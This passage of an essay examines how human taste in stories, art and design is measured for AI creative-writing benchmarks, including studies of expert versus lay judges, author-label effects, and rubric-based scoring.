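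Higashi also found that people mostly valued the same features in faces but gave them different weights. With artworks, most raters preferred figurative pictures to abstract ones, but 28% leaned the other way, so the average taste favours the kind of picture they like less. Preferences ran continuously from one side to the other rather than dividing raters into separate groups. However, individual differences were much smaller when 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, so the amount of private taste depends on the raters as well as on the art.

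Shared preferences were weaker for jokes than for any other collection. Predictions that were the same for everyone correlated only 0.34 with people's ratings, although predictions tailored to each person did somewhat better.

In *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks*, Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues (2023) found evidence that private taste depends partly on how a picture relates to the viewer's own life. They asked 45 people about their memories, interests and identity, chose photographs to match, and used a neural network to redo the photographs in the styles of existing artworks. People found the pictures made for them more appealing than pictures made for somebody else, and about as appealing as real artworks. This would be hard to explain if differences in private taste were just noise.

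The same paper estimates that shared taste accounts for only 10% to 20% of the stable variance in ratings of artworks, and treats this as the most that any model can explain if it is given the picture but no information about the viewer. Two such models had explained about 16% and 20% of the variance in ratings, so by this estimate they had little room to improve, though adding information about the viewer might help.

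### The Human Creativity Benchmark

Writing about AI-generated design, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* that professionals' disagreements about creative work reflect "genuine differences in taste, not measurement error". They distinguish convergence, where professionals apply the same standards, from divergence, where several judgements can be valid. They advise developers to make models reliable where judgements converge and easy to steer where they diverge.

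The *Human Creativity Benchmark* comes from Contra, a network of freelance creative professionals. The benchmark's page advertises the network to AI labs as a source of human taste, so Contra has a commercial interest in the idea that disagreement among professionals is valuable.

Twenty-eight professionals from 13 countries judged work in five domains: landing pages (the pages where visitors first arrive on a website), desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. The tasks followed three stages of a project: the models proposed directions (ideation), developed one into a concrete design (mockup) and made specific edits (refinement). For each prompt, a professional saw the output of four unnamed models, compared all six pairs and explained the choices. The professional then rated each output from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how appealing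 it looked.

The roughly 15,000 judgements are 5,940 pairwise choices, 5,940 marks and 3,675 written comments. The equal numbers of choices and marks are strange, because each person should give six choices and twelve marks per prompt. The released file also has only 3,174 choices.

Hopkins and colleagues report agreement as Kendall's W. If each W compares five raters, the usual number per domain, it converts to the average correlation between two raters' rankings, which is in brackets here:

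| | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images | 0.345 (0.18) | 0.436 (0.30) | 0.549 (0.44) |
| Landing pages | 0.484 (0.36) | 0.293 (0.12) | 0.333 (0.17) |

For advertising images, agreement rose at each stage. Hopkins and colleagues attribute this to a shift towards things people can check. Typography, for example, rose from 3% of mentions in the comments at ideation to about 34% at refinement. For landing pages, agreement fell after ideation. In that first stage, Claude Opus 4.6 won 80% of its comparisons, but by refinement all four models produced acceptable pages, and the professionals increasingly justified their choices by personal preference.

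This explanation is plausible, but agreement can also fall because there is less difference to judge. The four models' marks for landing pages at the mockup and refinement stages differed no more than chance could easily produce (p = 0.37 and 0.47). The same was true of six of the benchmark's 15 combinations of domain and stage.

In the earlier example, the variances were 0.25 for shared taste, 0.35 for private taste and 0.40 for error. Suppose that all the models then get better at landing pages. If the pages now differ little in ways that everyone cares about but still differ in style, the shared variance might fall to 0.05 while the private variance stays at 0.35. The correlation between two judges would then be 0.05/0.80, or 0.06. If the pages have instead become more alike in every respect, the shared variance might fall to 0.05 and the private variance to 0.07, which gives a correlation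 of 0.05/0.52, or 0.10. A small panel couldn't tell 0.06 from 0.10, but judges' correlation with their own later marks would be 0.50 in the first case, where half of the variance is error, and 0.23 in the second, where 77% is error.

Repeated ratings would settle whether disagreement is error or taste, but Hopkins and colleagues describe none. They measure convergence by agreement between raters and interpret low agreement as taste, which assumes the point in dispute. Bruder and colleagues studied ordinary speaking voices and found agreement about as low as that for landing pages at the mockup stage. (Their W of 0.14 for 62 listeners converts to an average correlation of 0.13 between listeners.) But they could attribute much of the disagreement to taste because every listener had rated every voice twice.

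The benchmark also reports Krippendorff's alpha for each model at each stage of each domain. Of the 60 values, 21 lie between -0.1 and 0.1, and only eight reach 0.40. These low values aren't good evidence of either taste or carelessness, because each alpha covers the work of a single model, which may vary little in quality, and because alpha also counts differences in leniency as disagreement. All four alphas for landing pages at the ideation stage were close to zero, even though the professionals clearly preferred Claude's pages.

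Comparing agreement across questions gives better support for the taste interpretation. Hopkins and colleagues report that the professionals agreed more about how well an output followed the prompt than about how appealing it looked. The same people answered both questions about the same outputs, so general carelessness can't easily explain the gap. But appeal might be harder to judge consistently, in which case part of the gap would be error.

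The written comments also help distinguish taste from error. One reviewer compared an advertising image to luxury fashion photography, while another thought it looked cheap. Someone clicking at random wouldn't have recognisable opinions like these. But people can give a good reason for a choice that they would reverse next week.

The design allows one more check without a second session. Someone who compares all six pairs of four outputs may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices produce at least one such circle 62.5% of the time, because only 24 of the 64 possible sets of answers fit a ranking. A careful judge with clear preferences should produce very few. Counting circles would therefore help detect random clicking, but not the influence of a mood that lasted the whole session.

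Another of the benchmark's findings, that no model led all three stages in any domain, depends on how wins are counted. For brand images, GPT Image 1.5 won the most comparisons at ideation, with 63%. But a table in the paper lists "win rates" that add up to 100% across the four models, so they are probably shares of first places. By that measure, Gemini 3 led at every stage, including ideation, where it led 38% to 33%. With panels this small, one professional could change the ideation result, and Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that having few participants limits the statistical significance of their findings.

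### Keeping disagreement in the data

Hopkins and colleagues draw on perspectivism, a broader movement in data annotation, the work of labelling examples for AI systems. Researchers usually collect several labels for each example and keep the majority's answer. Perspectivists argue that they should keep every person's label, because the disagreement contains information. If five readers give a joke 1 and five give it 5, the average is 3, the same as for a joke that all ten found mediocre. Only the first joke is a good choice for anyone, and it suits half the audience. Researchers who keep the separate marks can still calculate the average later, but they can't recover the marks from the average alone. A developer would also need the separate marks to build a judge for a particular person's taste.

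Some methods of cleaning data treat differences in taste as errors. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes. It starts with a guess at the right answers, estimates each observer's error rate from them, gives the more accurate observers more weight, and repeats. This works well if there is one right answer. But if seven readers like fast plots and three like lyrical prose, the method will treat the three as unreliable and give them less weight, moving the consensus even closer to the taste of the seven.

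The main objection to keeping all the disagreement is that careless ratings also look like differences in taste. In a table with one mark per story, a person who clicks at random looks just like a reader with highly original taste, because neither agrees with anyone else. If developers then train a model to reproduce the full range of ratings, some of what it learns will be noise. The objection is strongest for online surveys, where people earn money for finishing and can finish faster by not reading.

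Both sides can accept a rule that removes raters for giving inconsistent answers but not for disagreeing with other raters. Vessel and colleagues used such a rule in a 2023 online study of 243 people. They showed two of the pictures twice and excluded the 31 people whose two sets of answers had an average correlation below 0.4. This rule is safer than replacing raters who disagree with the others, as Wilmot and Keller did in their study of suspense, because a careful rater with unusual taste can stay in the study.

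The rule will exclude some careful people by bad luck, because two repeated pictures are a small sample. Others will fail because they have no strong preferences among the pictures. That is part of their taste, so excluding them makes private taste look firmer than it is. The rule can also let through raters who are consistent for the wrong reasons. Someone who always picks the option on the left will pass unless the options change sides, and someone who skims every story may pass by missing the same twist both times.

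## Experts, ordinary readers and the conditions of judging

Even after removing careless raters, researchers must choose which careful ones to ask. A panel of novelists and a panel of commuters can each give consistent marks but rank the same stories differently. Either panel might also judge differently if its members knew who wrote each story or had only ten seconds to choose.

The choice of judges can reverse a result. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), trained writers and lay readers compared the same pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by a model. The trained writers usually preferred the person's text, while the lay readers chose the model's slightly more often. But after the researchers trained a model on the books of the author it was imitating, the trained writers preferred the AI text too.

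### Imitating 50 authors

Twenty-eight writers took part. All but one were students or graduates of American master's (MFA) programmes in creative writing, and most had published in literary magazines. Chakrabarty and Dhillon chose 50 acclaimed authors with distinctive styles, from Ernest Hemingway to Sally Rooney, and picked a passage by each. For each passage they prepared a brief with 20 sample excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the passage. The writers had to turn the summary into 200 to 450 words in that style. They had no deadline and earned $75 per excerpt. Three writers imitated each author, which produced 150 human excerpts.

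Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote from the same briefs. For 30 of the authors, all living, Chakrabarty and Dhillon also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on examples. They bought each author's books, split them into passages and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained the model to produce the original passage from its description, leaving out the passage they would use in the test. Given a new description, the fine-tuned model wrote in something like the author's voice.

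The same 28 writers acted as expert judges, though never of their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people from the United States and Britain, recruited online. Judges saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt on the same content, without labels, and chose the better written one. In a second task they also saw the author's real passage and chose the imitation closer to it in style. Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair, and each group's verdict was its majority choice.

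| Share of pairs in which the majority chose the AI text | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written: prompted models | 17% | 56% |
| Better written: fine-tuned GPT-4o | 62% | 69% |
| Closer in style: prompted models | 28% | 47% |
| Closer in style: fine-tuned GPT-4o | 81% | 80% |

The experts preferred the human text to the prompted models' text in 82.7% of pairs. If each majority verdict counted as one arena vote, the experts would put the human writers about 270 Elo points above the prompted models, while the lay readers, judging the same texts, would put the models about 40 points above the human writers.

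These percentages describe panels, not individual readers, and majority voting makes a mild preference look stronger. If each reader independently had a 60% chance of choosing the AI text, a majority of three would choose it 65% of the time and a majority of five 68% of the time.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon write in their summary that lay readers "consistently preferred" AI writing, which is too strong for the prompted models. Lay readers preferred those models' writing in 84 of 150 pairs (56%), and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The larger companion study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, with 516 lay readers, is better evidence of a slight preference. Lay readers clearly preferred the fine-tuned model's writing.

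Fine-tuning GPT-4o mostly changed the experts' verdict. Among experts, it won 12% of its comparisons when given only the brief and 62% after fine-tuning. Among lay readers, it had already done best of the three prompted models, and fine-tuning made no significant difference. The experts' verdict for the fine-tuned model is less secure than their verdict against the prompted models, because the 62% is 56 of 90 pairs, and those pairs cover only 30 authors.

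### The judges' reasons

Every judge had to explain each choice in a few sentences and quote from the texts. Lay readers tended to favour writing that flowed well or was better organised or easier to follow. They often called a text moving or beautiful without explaining what made it so. One complained of "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences.

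Experts wrote more than ordinary readers, an average of 126 words against 79, and quoted more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure, and they marked texts down for repetition and overwriting. They also tended to notice the same details. Two praised the image of an enamel-blue pot in an imitation of Cheryl Strayed, and two criticised an imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining a class difference that the scene had already made obvious.

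Both excerpts in one pair described a man named Kant coming out to his friends and family by email. An expert and a lay reader disagreed about the second excerpt's informal style. The expert praised its idiosyncratic voice and internet slang, which suited the character. The lay reader had to reread it, found its conversational manner hard to follow, and chose the first excerpt for its simple language.

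Experts' longer explanations don't prove that they perceive more, since these expert writers had all taught undergraduate writing classes and were used to justifying such verdicts. A reader can also respond to a technique without being able to name it. An expert and a lay reader both chose the fine-tuned model's imitation of Marilynne Robinson. The expert admired the rhythm of a series of parallel clauses, and the lay reader called another line from the excerpt beautiful.

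### When the writers learned the source

A few weeks later, 21 of the 28 writers gave hour-long interviews. Each received a list of 15 pairs beforehand. In ten, another judge had preferred an AI text to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI text to another person's.

Many of the writers were shaken. One felt "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at spotting AI writing. Another began to doubt their grasp of language after losing to a model at imitating Roxane Gay, a writer they admired. A third returned to their own work and asked, "What is something that can't be mimicked?" Some were more disappointed by their own choices than by other people's because, as one put it, "you want to always be picking the person".

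Others questioned how they had judged. One writer realised they had mostly looked for readability and might have passed over something more unusual. Several attributed the result to the amount of text the model had learned from. Some placed the value of writing in the thinking and feeling that go into it rather than in the finished page, which may be a good reason to write but doesn't help a judge who has only the page.

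The choice of pairs probably made the experience worse. The list included only pairs that the AI had won, although experts preferred the human text in most of the comparisons with prompted models. A writer who saw a random sample of their own verdicts would have had less reason to lose confidence. The interviews are good evidence of how writers feel when they learn that they preferred AI text, but they can't show how often the writers' judgement failed, or whether preferring the AI text was a failure.

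### Better perception or a trained taste

One explanation for the gap between experts and lay readers is that experts notice more, as Hume's true judges do. A cliché that tires a writer who has read it a hundred times may seem fresh to someone who reads three novels a year. On this view, lay readers would move towards the experts' verdict if they read more.

The other explanation is that creative-writing programmes teach a particular taste. One of the interviewed writers compared AI's uniformity to "the homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs", and another pointed out that the students arrive having read the same books. The complaint about the Ernaux imitation follows a well-known workshop rule, "show, don't tell". Graduates and students of these programmes also wrote the human excerpts, so the experts were comparing prose from their own tradition with a machine's. The experts' agreement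 fits either explanation, since they may have noticed the same flaw or learned the same rule.

The experts may have changed their minds because fine-tuning removed real faults, such as clichés and awkward phrasing, or because it moved the prose towards the kind of literary fiction admired in MFA programmes.

Whether lay readers have reason to follow an expert ranking depends on why experts and lay readers disagree. If experts notice faults that would eventually bother anyone, their ranking is useful advice, but if they have a different taste, a lay reader who follows them will end up with stories that are harder to enjoy.

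Researchers could plant flaws in stories to test whether experts and lay readers choose differently because experts notice more or because the two groups value different things. They might have a character sit down in a booth and later fall off a chair, or insert a line that contradicts the narrator's age. They could check whether experts find more of these flaws, then point the flaws out to lay readers and ask them to choose again. Lay readers who change their minds had missed something they care about, while those who see the flaw and keep their choice value something else.

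Another test would be to use experts from other traditions, such as romance editors, Japanese novelists and critics who never took a writing course. They are all practised readers, but they learned different rules. If they mostly agree with the MFA writers, perception is the better explanation, but if each group prefers work that resembles its own, taste is the better one. Testing students before and after a programme would be less informative, because their choices would change under either explanation.

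There is a little evidence on each side. The lay reader who disliked the conversational voice had noticed it, so that disagreement was about taste. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) reports on visitors to a public library who read two stories containing grammatical errors and phrasing influenced by English. None of them mentioned these problems. Translators and translation students had raised them in earlier experiments with the same stories, but they were looking for signs of AI, while the library visitors only had to decide how much they liked each story. Neither case shows how much of the gap comes from perception and how much from taste.

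### Professional judges on Hemingway-bench

Surge AI recruited the professional writers for its Hemingway-bench leaderboard from its own platform, choosing people who had scored highly at both writing and evaluating writing over hundreds of earlier tasks. Some prompts were typical requests to AI, such as bedtime stories, business documents and emails to landlords. Others were harder, such as a request to write in the style of 1950s Beat poetry.

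The writers also explained their choices in the blind comparisons. They rated eight narrower qualities, which included coherence, truthfulness and how well a response reflected what the person wanted but hadn't said. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places, although all three are now out of date.

Surge AI argues that this slow procedure catches faults that casual voters miss. It claims that people on crowd voting sites often spend only a few seconds on a comparison and reward confident prose and polished formatting, but it gives no figures for this. Because Surge AI sells human ratings, it would be useful to have ordinary readers judge the same pairs and to publish the results for both groups.

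Surge AI's method of choosing judges could also favor a particular taste. The company doesn't explain how a writer earns a high platform score for evaluation. If high scores go to people who agree with earlier judges, the company is selecting for a house style, and the panel's agreement will partly reflect that selection. A screenwriter also has no obvious advantage in judging an email to a landlord. A better test would be whether tenants would send it and whether landlords respond well.

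### What labels change

Farrell cites a 2024 study by Porter and Machery as an early example of readers preferring AI work when they didn't know its source. People in the study couldn't tell AI-generated English poems from human ones, and rated the AI poems more favourably. Later experiments have also varied what readers believe about the source.

One of the largest studies is *Bot or not*, which researchers at Villanova University published in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each reader that the author was a person or an AI, sometimes falsely.

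On average, readers rated the ChatGPT stories as better and more absorbing. They also rated stories higher when they thought a person had written them, whoever the real author was. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to AI stories presented as human-written.

The effect of the label is the more secure of these findings, because readers saw the same stories under both labels, so differences between the stories can't explain it. The advantage for AI is based on three stories from each side. A sample of 1,682 readers was enough to establish that these three ChatGPT stories did better than these three human ones, but another three human stories might have won. Time's headline, *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026), generalises much further than six stories allow.

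In two further experiments, 905 people read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick out the human one. They were right 52% of the time in one experiment and about 40% in the other. If about half of the 905 people took part in each experiment, guessing would almost never produce a result as low as 40%, which suggests that those readers did detect a difference but mistook the AI's story for the human one. News reports took the results to mean that readers can't tell the difference. People who knew more about AI guessed better, while familiarity with fiction had no effect.

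Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect of author labels. They used two stories of about 200 words, both by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some readers saw a human author's name, J. Taylor, some saw Claude named as the author, and the rest saw no author line. After excluding people who couldn't remember the label or failed a question about the story, 254 readers remained.

| Author line | Average rating, 1 to 7 | Typical guess at writing time |
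|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| AI | 4.52 | 6 minutes |
| None | 4.37 | 75 minutes |

This doesn't contradict *Bot or not*. Stories labelled as human-written scored 0.20 points higher than those labelled as AI-written, and the published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval from about -0.24 to 0.64. The result is consistent with a small advantage for the AI label, no effect, or a penalty of more than half a point. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect small effects. PsyPost describes a much larger project, with sixteen experiments and 27,491 participants, in which people consistently valued creative writing less when they believed AI had produced it. A penalty for the AI label probably exists, but Todasco and Cesare's results suggest that it may be small for very short fiction.

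The AI label cut readers' typical estimate of how long a story had taken to write from 148 minutes to 6, but barely changed their ratings. Readers who gave longer estimates also enjoyed the story more (a correlation of 0.29), and Todasco and Cesare suggest that people enjoy a story more when they think the author worked hard on it. For one of the stories, their statistical model can fit this explanation to the nearly unchanged ratings only if the label lowered enjoyment by 1 point through the time estimates and raised it by 1.1 points in some other way. A simpler explanation is that people who enjoy a story assume it took longer to write. An experiment could test this by giving readers different writing times for the same story.

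A small average effect can also hide differences between readers. Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written than one labelled as human, while readers with a high opinion of AI made no such distinction. *Bot or not* found a similar link between attitudes to AI and ratings of stories labelled as AI. The size of the penalty will therefore depend on whom a study recruits, and it may change as people get used to AI.

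It is also unclear whether labels make people rate AI work lower or human work higher. Zhang and Gosline (2023) argued that they make people rate human work higher in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, an earlier study of persuasive writing. Separating the two effects requires an unlabelled version for comparison. In *Know Your Author*, the unlabelled stories scored lowest, which fits neither explanation well, though the differences could easily be chance.

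Labels may also affect ratings more than behaviour. The Conversation's *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated a story lower if they thought AI had written it, but were willing to spend just as much time and money on it. Sales figures seem to conflict with this. Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* mentions a study of more than 14,000 self-published books, in which those with signs of AI writing sold less than the others. But the books probably also differed in their covers, marketing and author recognition, so the sales gap may have little to do with readers' feelings about AI.

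### Whether to hide the author

Hiding the author stops a model's reputation from swaying the votes, but it also withholds information that readers may have good reason to care about. According to *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), the meaning of a text depends as much on who people think wrote it, and why, as on the words. Someone might value a poem about a mother's death partly because they believe the poet lost a mother. If they learn that a model wrote it, they can reasonably value it less because nobody was grieving, even if their opinion of its rhythm and imagery stays the same.

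A blind score predicts what people will think of the words alone. To predict how they will respond to a book with its author's name on the cover, researchers need a test in which readers are told who wrote the text. The gap between the two scores would help a publisher decide whether AI-written fiction will sell once readers know what it is.

Removing the author's name doesn't stop readers from guessing. Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, gave 144 students in Tokyo a mixture of unlabelled human and AI haiku and asked them to rate each one and guess its source. The ratings depended more on whether students thought a person had written the haiku than on whether a person had. Belief in a human author may have raised the ratings, or students may have assumed that the haiku they liked were human. Either way, asking people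 to guess the author in the same survey encourages them to judge with that question in mind. It is better to ask for ratings first and ask about authorship at the end.

The experts in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study may also have been guessing which texts were AI-written. Nobody told them, but the output of some prompted models had recognisable features, including clichés and ornate language. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that experts used these features to tell AI text from human text, and that fine-tuning removed them. If so, some of the 82.7% preference for human writing could be a reaction to AI rather than to the prose. Researchers could get some idea of how much by asking the judges afterwards which texts they had suspected, and analysing separately the pairs that aroused no suspicion.

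### Order, time and length

The order in which judges read two texts can affect which one they prefer. In four examples that Chakrabarty and Dhillon print with their sources, the human text is Excerpt 1 and the AI text is Excerpt 2. That could be a coincidence or the order they chose for printing. But if the human text always came first, any tendency to favour the text read last would have helped the AI with both groups of judges. This tendency wouldn't explain why the groups disagreed, since both saw the same pairs. Showing each pair in both orders to different judges removes the problem.

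Farrell gave each of 20 library visitors three complete Italian stories in random order, replacing the titles with an oval, a hexagon and a star because these shapes don't suggest a ranking. One story was by Alberto Moravia, a famous twentieth-century novelist, and ChatGPT-4o had written the other two to resemble it. Nobody identified Moravia, and one reader's description of the author they had in mind fits Nick Hornby. The AI stories averaged 7.33 and 7.42 out of 10 and Moravia's averaged 6.83, but only 18 people rated all three, an average of three for each of the six possible orders, so the differences could easily be chance.

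The visitors had about 45 minutes, more than enough to read 4,764 words at Farrell's assumed speed of 200 words a minute. At that speed, two excerpts of 450 words take four and a half minutes. Someone who votes after ten seconds has read about 33 words, or has skimmed and looked at the layout. A site could record how long each vote takes and discard those that are too fast to involve reading. But sometimes a quick judgement is the right one to measure, because people glance at an advertising slogan for only a second or two, and a panel that studied it for five minutes would be a poor guide to how well it works.

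Long sessions are a problem because readers get tired. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that people became worse at telling AI-written news from human-written news after about 30 articles in a row. Spotting a source is a different task from judging a story, so this doesn't show that 30 stories is a safe limit. Researchers can test for fatigue by showing some judges the same pair of stories early in the session and again near the end, and showing other judges that pair only near the end.

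In the time it takes to read Farrell's three stories, a judge could read about 16 excerpts of 300 words, so a test using excerpts can cover more authors or more models. Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that a short passage isolates style and voice, which a writer has to sustain in a longer work too, but acknowledge that passages of up to 450 words may not reflect plot, character development or structure. The fine-tuned model therefore won at writing paragraphs from a detailed summary. A mystery writer with plain prose and a brilliant solution would do badly in such a test, while a model that writes beautiful sentences could come first even if it had no idea how to end a story.

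## Whether quality can be written down as criteria

When judges only have to say which of two stories is better, some will never think about the ending. A benchmark's makers can avoid this with a rubric, a set of separate questions about the ending, the plot, the voice and whatever else they think matters, whose answers are combined into a score. Teachers and writing competitions used rubrics long before AI. A rubric lets everyone see what a score is for, but it helps to rank stories only if the stories that score well are also good.

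### Adding up the parts

In the simplest kind of rubric, a story gets a mark s for each question, and each question has a weight w:

score = w1 × s1 + w2 × s2 + ... + wn × sn

Suppose a magazine marks stories from 0 to 10 on character, plot, style and originality, then averages the four marks. A story with 9, 9, 9 and 1 gets 7, and so does a story with four 7s. An editor who thinks one terrible mark should count for more can choose another formula. The geometric mean (multiply the four marks and take the fourth root) gives the first story 5.2 and the second 7. Using only the lowest mark gives them 1 and 7.

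All these formulas assume that a higher mark on one question never makes a story worse, whatever the rest of the story is like. That is reasonable for spelling but less reasonable for vivid description. A close description of the monster may improve an adventure story but ruin a ghost story that depends on keeping the monster out of sight. A separate rubric for ghost stories would not fully solve the magazine's problem, because some ghost stories are better for showing the monster.

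### Sibley on grace and delicacy

In *Aesthetic Concepts*, the philosopher Sibley (1959) gives a general reason to expect such exceptions. He distinguishes two kinds of remark about art. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can see that a novel has many characters, or that a play has a reconciliation scene in its fifth act. Seeing that a poem is moving, or that an episode strikes a false note, also takes some sensitivity. He calls words like "moving", "graceful" and "delicate" aesthetic terms.

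Sibley accepts that aesthetic terms apply because of non-aesthetic features. A vase may be delicate because of its pale colour and curving lines, for example. But he argues that no list of such features, however long, guarantees that a thing is delicate. He supports this by comparing aesthetic terms with other words.

The word "square" has a strict definition: four equal sides and four right angles. Nobody can list everything that counts as intelligence, but being good at chess always counts towards it, and a person with enough such abilities is undeniably intelligent. A contract exists if there is an offer and an acceptance, unless something like fraud or duress defeats it. In all these cases, someone can tell from a description alone that the word applies.

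"Delicate" is different, because a description of a pale, slim, gently curving vase could equally fit a delicate vase or a merely insipid one. Other features don't even consistently suggest one quality. Regular metre and rhyme, for example, give some poems their power but make others monotonous. More precise descriptions don't help, because the exact shade that makes one picture delicate can spoil another.

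Plain features can, however, rule out an aesthetic term. If a painting consists of a few pale blue and pale grey bars on a fawn background, nobody needs to see it to know that it isn't gaudy.

A benchmark's makers could object that they don't need a guarantee. Sibley imagines a man with no sensitivity who studies what other people call delicate, works out some rules and often gives the right answer. The man is guessing, and a slight change in an object could ruin his calculations. But if his rules picked the better of two stories 80% of the time, they would be good enough to rank models over thousands of stories, as long as his mistakes didn't favour any one model. That condition could fail, because a model whose stories have all the usual features of good fiction but are still insipid would benefit from the same mistake every time.

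Another objection is that aesthetic qualities depend on plain features, so a complete description of a story must settle whether it is moving, since two copies of the same story can't differ in this. That seems right, but a complete description of a story is its text. The resulting rule, that any story with exactly these words is moving, applies only to that story and can't be used to mark others.

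The line between plain and aesthetic features is also hard to draw exactly. Sibley admits a border area, where people move easily from "bright colours" to "gay". He also admits possible exceptions, where a plain description may be enough to establish an aesthetic judgement. For example, saying that a face has one rheumy eye, one missing eye and a warty nose may be enough to establish that it is hideous. He thinks such exceptions are rare and more likely with negative terms.

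His argument also leaves open whether a work is good, which he treats as a separate question. Rubric writers can therefore avoid the argument by having markers judge directly whether a story is moving, instead of counting features that moving stories tend to have. Most literary rubrics include such questions, but to answer them markers need the sensitivity that the criteria were meant to replace.

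### Fourteen questions about a story

*Art or Artifice?*, which Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and colleagues published in 2024, was an influential early attempt at such a rubric for AI-written fiction. They adapted a test of creative thinking that the psychologist Ellis Paul Torrance developed in the 1960s. In the test, people might list unusual uses for a tin can, and the researcher scores how many ideas they have (fluency), how varied the ideas are (flexibility), how rare they are (originality) and how detailed they are (elaboration).

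Chakrabarty and colleagues grouped 14 yes-or-no tests of a finished story under the same four headings, some of which they had to redefine. Fluency, for example, can't be a count of ideas when there is only one story, so it covers matters such as pacing, coherence and the ending. Experts in creative writing then applied the tests to 48 stories. Those by professional authors passed three to ten times as many tests as those by chatbots, depending on the chatbot.

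The same experts agreed less about whether a story held together than about whether its theme was original, which is surprising because coherence sounds easier to check. One possible reason is that literary stories leave gaps on purpose, so two experts can notice the same gap and disagree about whether it is a fault.

A fixed list of questions also suits some requests better than others. A question about whether the theme is original, for example, is irrelevant to an email to a landlord. *WritingBench*, a benchmark that covers six broad areas of writing and 100 narrower ones, therefore uses one language model to write new criteria for each request and a second, trained for the purpose, to mark the answers. The criteria can then fit the request, but what counts as good writing depends on the model that writes them, and marks for different requests no longer rest on the same standard.

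### Ten ingredients in 500 words

Lech Mazur, who runs several public tests of language models, built a benchmark that combines checks on instructions with judgements of craft. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes its original version. Each model wrote 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words, and every story had to include ten assigned elements: a character, an object, a concept, an attribute, an action, a method, a setting, a timeframe, a motivation and a tone. Seven language models then marked each story from 0 to 10 on 16 questions. Six of these covered character, plot, atmosphere, storytelling craft, originality and cohesion. The other ten covered how well the story used each element. (A later version had 18 questions.)

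The reported score was the average mark. If all 16 questions counted equally, the ten elements made up 62.5% of it. A story that got 9 for every element and 5 for everything else would average 7.5, while a better-written story that got 6 for every element and 9 for everything else would average about 7.1.

The required elements also affect what kind of story a model can write. Ten elements in 500 words leaves an average of 50 words for each, and a good writer with a free choice would probably use fewer elements. Giving every model the same elements makes their stories easy to compare, and making a random collection of elements feel natural takes skill. But a model could be very good at this and still be mediocre at writing stories with one idea.

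Mazur has since replaced the marks with pairwise comparisons, in which model judges read two stories written for the same elements. A formula related to Elo turns the results into ratings centred on zero. According to Epoch AI, a model's rating can now change because other models have joined or left the leaderboard, even if its own stories are the same. Epoch AI's overall index requires scores on a fixed scale, so Epoch AI stopped updating its copy of the results after the August 2025 leaderboard.

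A benchmark could also drop the craft questions and score only whether a text meets its constraints. If a model scores a perfect 1.00 on 50 such tasks, that is good evidence that it follows instructions of that kind, although a model that fails 5.8% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect run. The score doesn't measure whether any of the 50 texts is worth reading, since the moon poem with the dreadful opening would also have scored 1.00. The test also can't distinguish between two models that both get full marks.

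### Marks for culture, emotion and philosophy

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, wrote criteria for the most interpretive parts of literary criticism. Their rubric has twelve criteria, four each for how a story represents culture and power, how it represents emotion, and how it deals with philosophical questions. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 100 short stories from 1 to 5 on these criteria and revised its scores over five rounds. The 20 AI stories among them came from a 2024 collection and were written by versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama, so they are a poor guide to current models.

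| Stories | Culture | Emotion | Philosophy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 canonical (Chekhov, Kafka, Woolf and others) | 3.96 | 4.15 | 3.95 | 4.02 |
| 30 from commercial genre magazines | 3.83 | 4.04 | 3.68 | 3.85 |
| 20 by language models | 2.55 | 3.36 | 2.59 | 2.83 |

Wang and Zhou conclude that models come closest to human writers on emotion, which models can learn from patterns in existing fiction, and fall further behind where a writer has to take a position. The gaps follow this pattern, but the rubric scores showed no statistically reliable difference between the canonical stories and the magazine stories. The magazine stories may be better than their reputation, or the scores may mostly distinguish competent published fiction from everything else.

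A second test casts more doubt on the marks. GPT-5-mini marked every story again from its title and author alone. The overall averages changed by at most 0.05 points, and the averages within each group by at most 0.09. Wang and Zhou treat this as evidence that the marks are robust. They argue that the model can't have been recalling reputations, because the AI stories have none and their marks barely changed either. But the model can't have been assessing text it hadn't been given. Its marks may reflect critics' opinions of Kafka, for example, and low marks for titles it didn't recognise. Group averages can match even if the marks for individual stories don't, so the text may still have affected the marks when it was provided.

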